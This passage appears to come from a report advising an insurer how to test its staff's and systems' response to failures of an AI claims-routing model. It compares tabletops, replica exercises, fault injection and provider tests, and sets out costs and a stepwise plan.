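No published study seems to compare types of exercise for cyber and AI incidents. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, identified 140 papers on tabletops and reviewed 14 in detail to help computing teachers adopt the method. Borchers (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, says that tabletops are much lighter than technical exercises on simulated networks and also suit less technical roles, such as IT managers. This is a reason to choose tabletops for managers, but it doesn't show that they prepare managers better than technical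 exercises do.

A fair test would randomly assign claims teams to a tabletop or a replica session, then give every team the same hidden fault a month later. If 80% of the replica teams and 50% of the tabletop teams would report it within 15 minutes, researchers would need about 39 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The insurer has only one team, so it can't run this test by itself.

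### AI exercises held or planned since 2024

Public descriptions of AI exercises are mostly about discussions:

- CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* covers two tabletops run by the US cybersecurity agency. In the first, in June 2024, more than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated security incident in an AI-enabled system, CISA reports. No real system failed.
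- The second CISA tabletop tried out a draft playbook for cooperating on AI security incidents. It tested a document, and again no system failed.
- RAND's European exercises used the fictional FlowGPT, so there was no real model to break.
- In another series, "Day After AGI", participants play senior US officials who must recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI, according to RAND. These are also discussions, with no injected fault.
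- Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a crisis simulation with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. It doesn't mention making any system fail.
- Global Resilience Federation's *Operational Resilience Series* (2026) announced "AI Interrupted", a three-hour online tabletop scheduled for 24 June 2026. Its subject, disruption to work that depends on AI, is the closest to the insurer's problem, but the announced format was a discussion.

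*G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that G7 finance ministers have approved tabletop exercises on advanced AI. They had not announced a date by 17 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The Bank of England is considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial system, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). A stress test can calculate the losses from a scenario without making any model fail.

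This list gives the insurer no published live AI exercise to copy, though companies may run such exercises without publishing them. The closest precedents are laboratory experiments on software agents and the medical trials that gave clinicians wrong advice.

### Staff time, preparation and disruption

Seminars require the least commitment to planning and training and full-scale exercises the most, according to *Continuum of Exercises*, part of a course by FEMA, the US emergency management agency. NCTTRAC, a regional trauma council in Texas, gives typical preparation times in *CMS Workshop Slides Training and Testing* (2018), which it prepared for US health providers. A tabletop or drill takes two to three months to develop, a functional exercise six to nine months, and a full-scale exercise a year or more.

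Official cost figures are scarce and incomplete. CMS's *Emergency Preparedness Requirements for Medicare and Medicaid Participating Providers and Suppliers* estimates that a US hospital without a certain accreditation spends about $2,900 on its two required annual exercises, for nine hours' work by an administrator, a nurse and a facilities director. The estimate doesn't distinguish tabletops from live exercises or include other participants' time, which can be the main obstacle. In *Disaster preparedness of Australian hospital networks*, interviewees said that the high cost of covering for clinicians limited attendance at disaster training.

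The only available cost figure for secret penetration tests of live financial systems comes from SureCloud, a compliance software vendor. SureCloud estimates that these tests cost £200,000 or more, compared with £10,000 to £50,000 for most ordinary penetration tests.

The insurer could estimate its own costs in hours:

| Work | Tabletop | First replica exercise | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | 8 (four managers for two hours) | 54 (twelve handlers for four and a half hours, including debriefing) | 54 |
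| Preparing the material | 16 | 10 (two people check 50 routes at six minutes each) | 10 |
| Control team | – | 24 | 24 |
| Building or updating the replica and proxy | – | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 24 | 168 | 96 |

The hours for the control team, the engineering and the tabletop's preparation are guesses, and a complicated claims system could take weeks to copy. On these figures, a first replica exercise takes seven times as many hours as a tabletop, and a repeat takes four times as many. If the insurer also wants to know how many correct routes its handlers wrongly change, two people must check the other 550 claims, which adds 110 hours.

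These hours don't include the disruption. While the handlers work on old claims, about 600 new ones will wait unless the insurer pays other people to handle them.

### Seven methods compared

The methods can overlap. For example, the insurer's afternoon exercise with altered routes uses a proxy inside a replica. The preparation times are rough estimates for a small organisation starting from nothing.

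| Method | What it can show | Main risk | Cost | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Who can decide what, and gaps in plans and contracts | False confidence about what staff would notice | A few managers' time | Days to weeks |
| Simulator session | Whether a crew can recognise and contain a known type of fault | Staff learn the wrong symptoms | Handlers' and instructors' time | Weeks |
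| Staging replica | How staff handle faults, and how fast a backlog grows | A forgotten connection to production | Handlers' time and a second system to maintain | Weeks |
| Injection proxy | The response to faults whose size and timing the team controls | Unrealistic errors, or altered answers left in a cache | Engineering time | Days to weeks |
| Degraded stand-in | The response to mistakes that a model really makes | Errors that are too easy to spot, or too many of them | A second model and people to check its answers | Days for a smaller model, weeks for a fine-tuned one |
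| Provider-run test | Whether the provider notices and responds | Harm to other customers if the test isn't isolated | The provider's engineers, plus negotiations and legal work | Months |
| Live exposure | Behaviour under real load, with real consequences | Wrong decisions for customers | Monitoring, correction and compensation | Months, after tests in a replica |

### A sequence for the insurer

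A step is worth taking only if its result could change what the insurer does next. The insurer could proceed in this order:

1. **List the connections.** An engineer uses the gateway log to list every program that called the model last month, and asks suppliers about their software. If an essential program has no fallback, the insurer builds one before switching anything off.

2. **Hold a tabletop.** Managers agree who can stop the model, where handlers report problems, and what happens to claims already paid. The insurer may find that it lacks the basics. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, takes that figure from a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks. If the insurer has no off switch or reporting route, it should fix that first, because a live exercise would only confirm a known weakness.

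3. **Switch the model off in the replica.** The duty engineer uses the off switch, and the handlers sort by hand for an hour. At eight minutes a claim, for example, a four-hour outage would leave 240 claims waiting. If the insurer can't tolerate that backlog, it needs a second provider before it tries an outage in production.

4. **Switch it off in production, with notice.** Fifteen minutes would affect about 38 claims and could reveal programs missing from the list. This step addresses the worry about hidden connections without giving anyone a false answer. If an essential program fails, the insurer restores the model at once and returns to step 1.

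5. **Test the monitor on copied answers.** If it reliably catches a fault of one wrong route in twelve, the next exercise can focus on how staff respond to its alarm. If it doesn't, the handlers are the main defence, and the insurer needs to measure what they notice.

6. **Alter 50 routes in the replica.** The insurer sets a minimum beforehand, such as 40 caught. If the handlers catch fewer, it improves the review screen, trains them in simulator sessions and repeats the exercise. It doesn't need to expose customers to a weakness that it has already found. If the handlers catch 45, their true catch rate could still be anywhere from 78% to 97%, assuming the 50 results are independent.

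7. **Repeat with a stand-in's mistakes.** Senior handlers first remove the absurd ones. If the catch rate drops from 90% to 60%, the proxy's errors were probably too easy, and the insurer goes back to improving its defences.

8. **Ask the provider for a test with a sealed date.** This checks whether the insurer's reference claims and the provider's own monitors detect a worse model. If the provider refuses, the insurer has to rely more on its own checks, but the refusal doesn't justify giving customers false answers instead.

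9. **Decide whether live false answers would add anything.** The insurer compares a fault-free hour in the replica with normal work. If handlers change about as many routes in both, the replica is probably a fair guide, and live exposure is hard to justify. If they change many more in the replica, the catch rate from step 6 may be too high. The insurer should then try monthly sessions in which most afternoons contain no fault. If handlers remain unusually suspicious after several months, it could alter routes in production, but hold every affected decision until someone has checked it.
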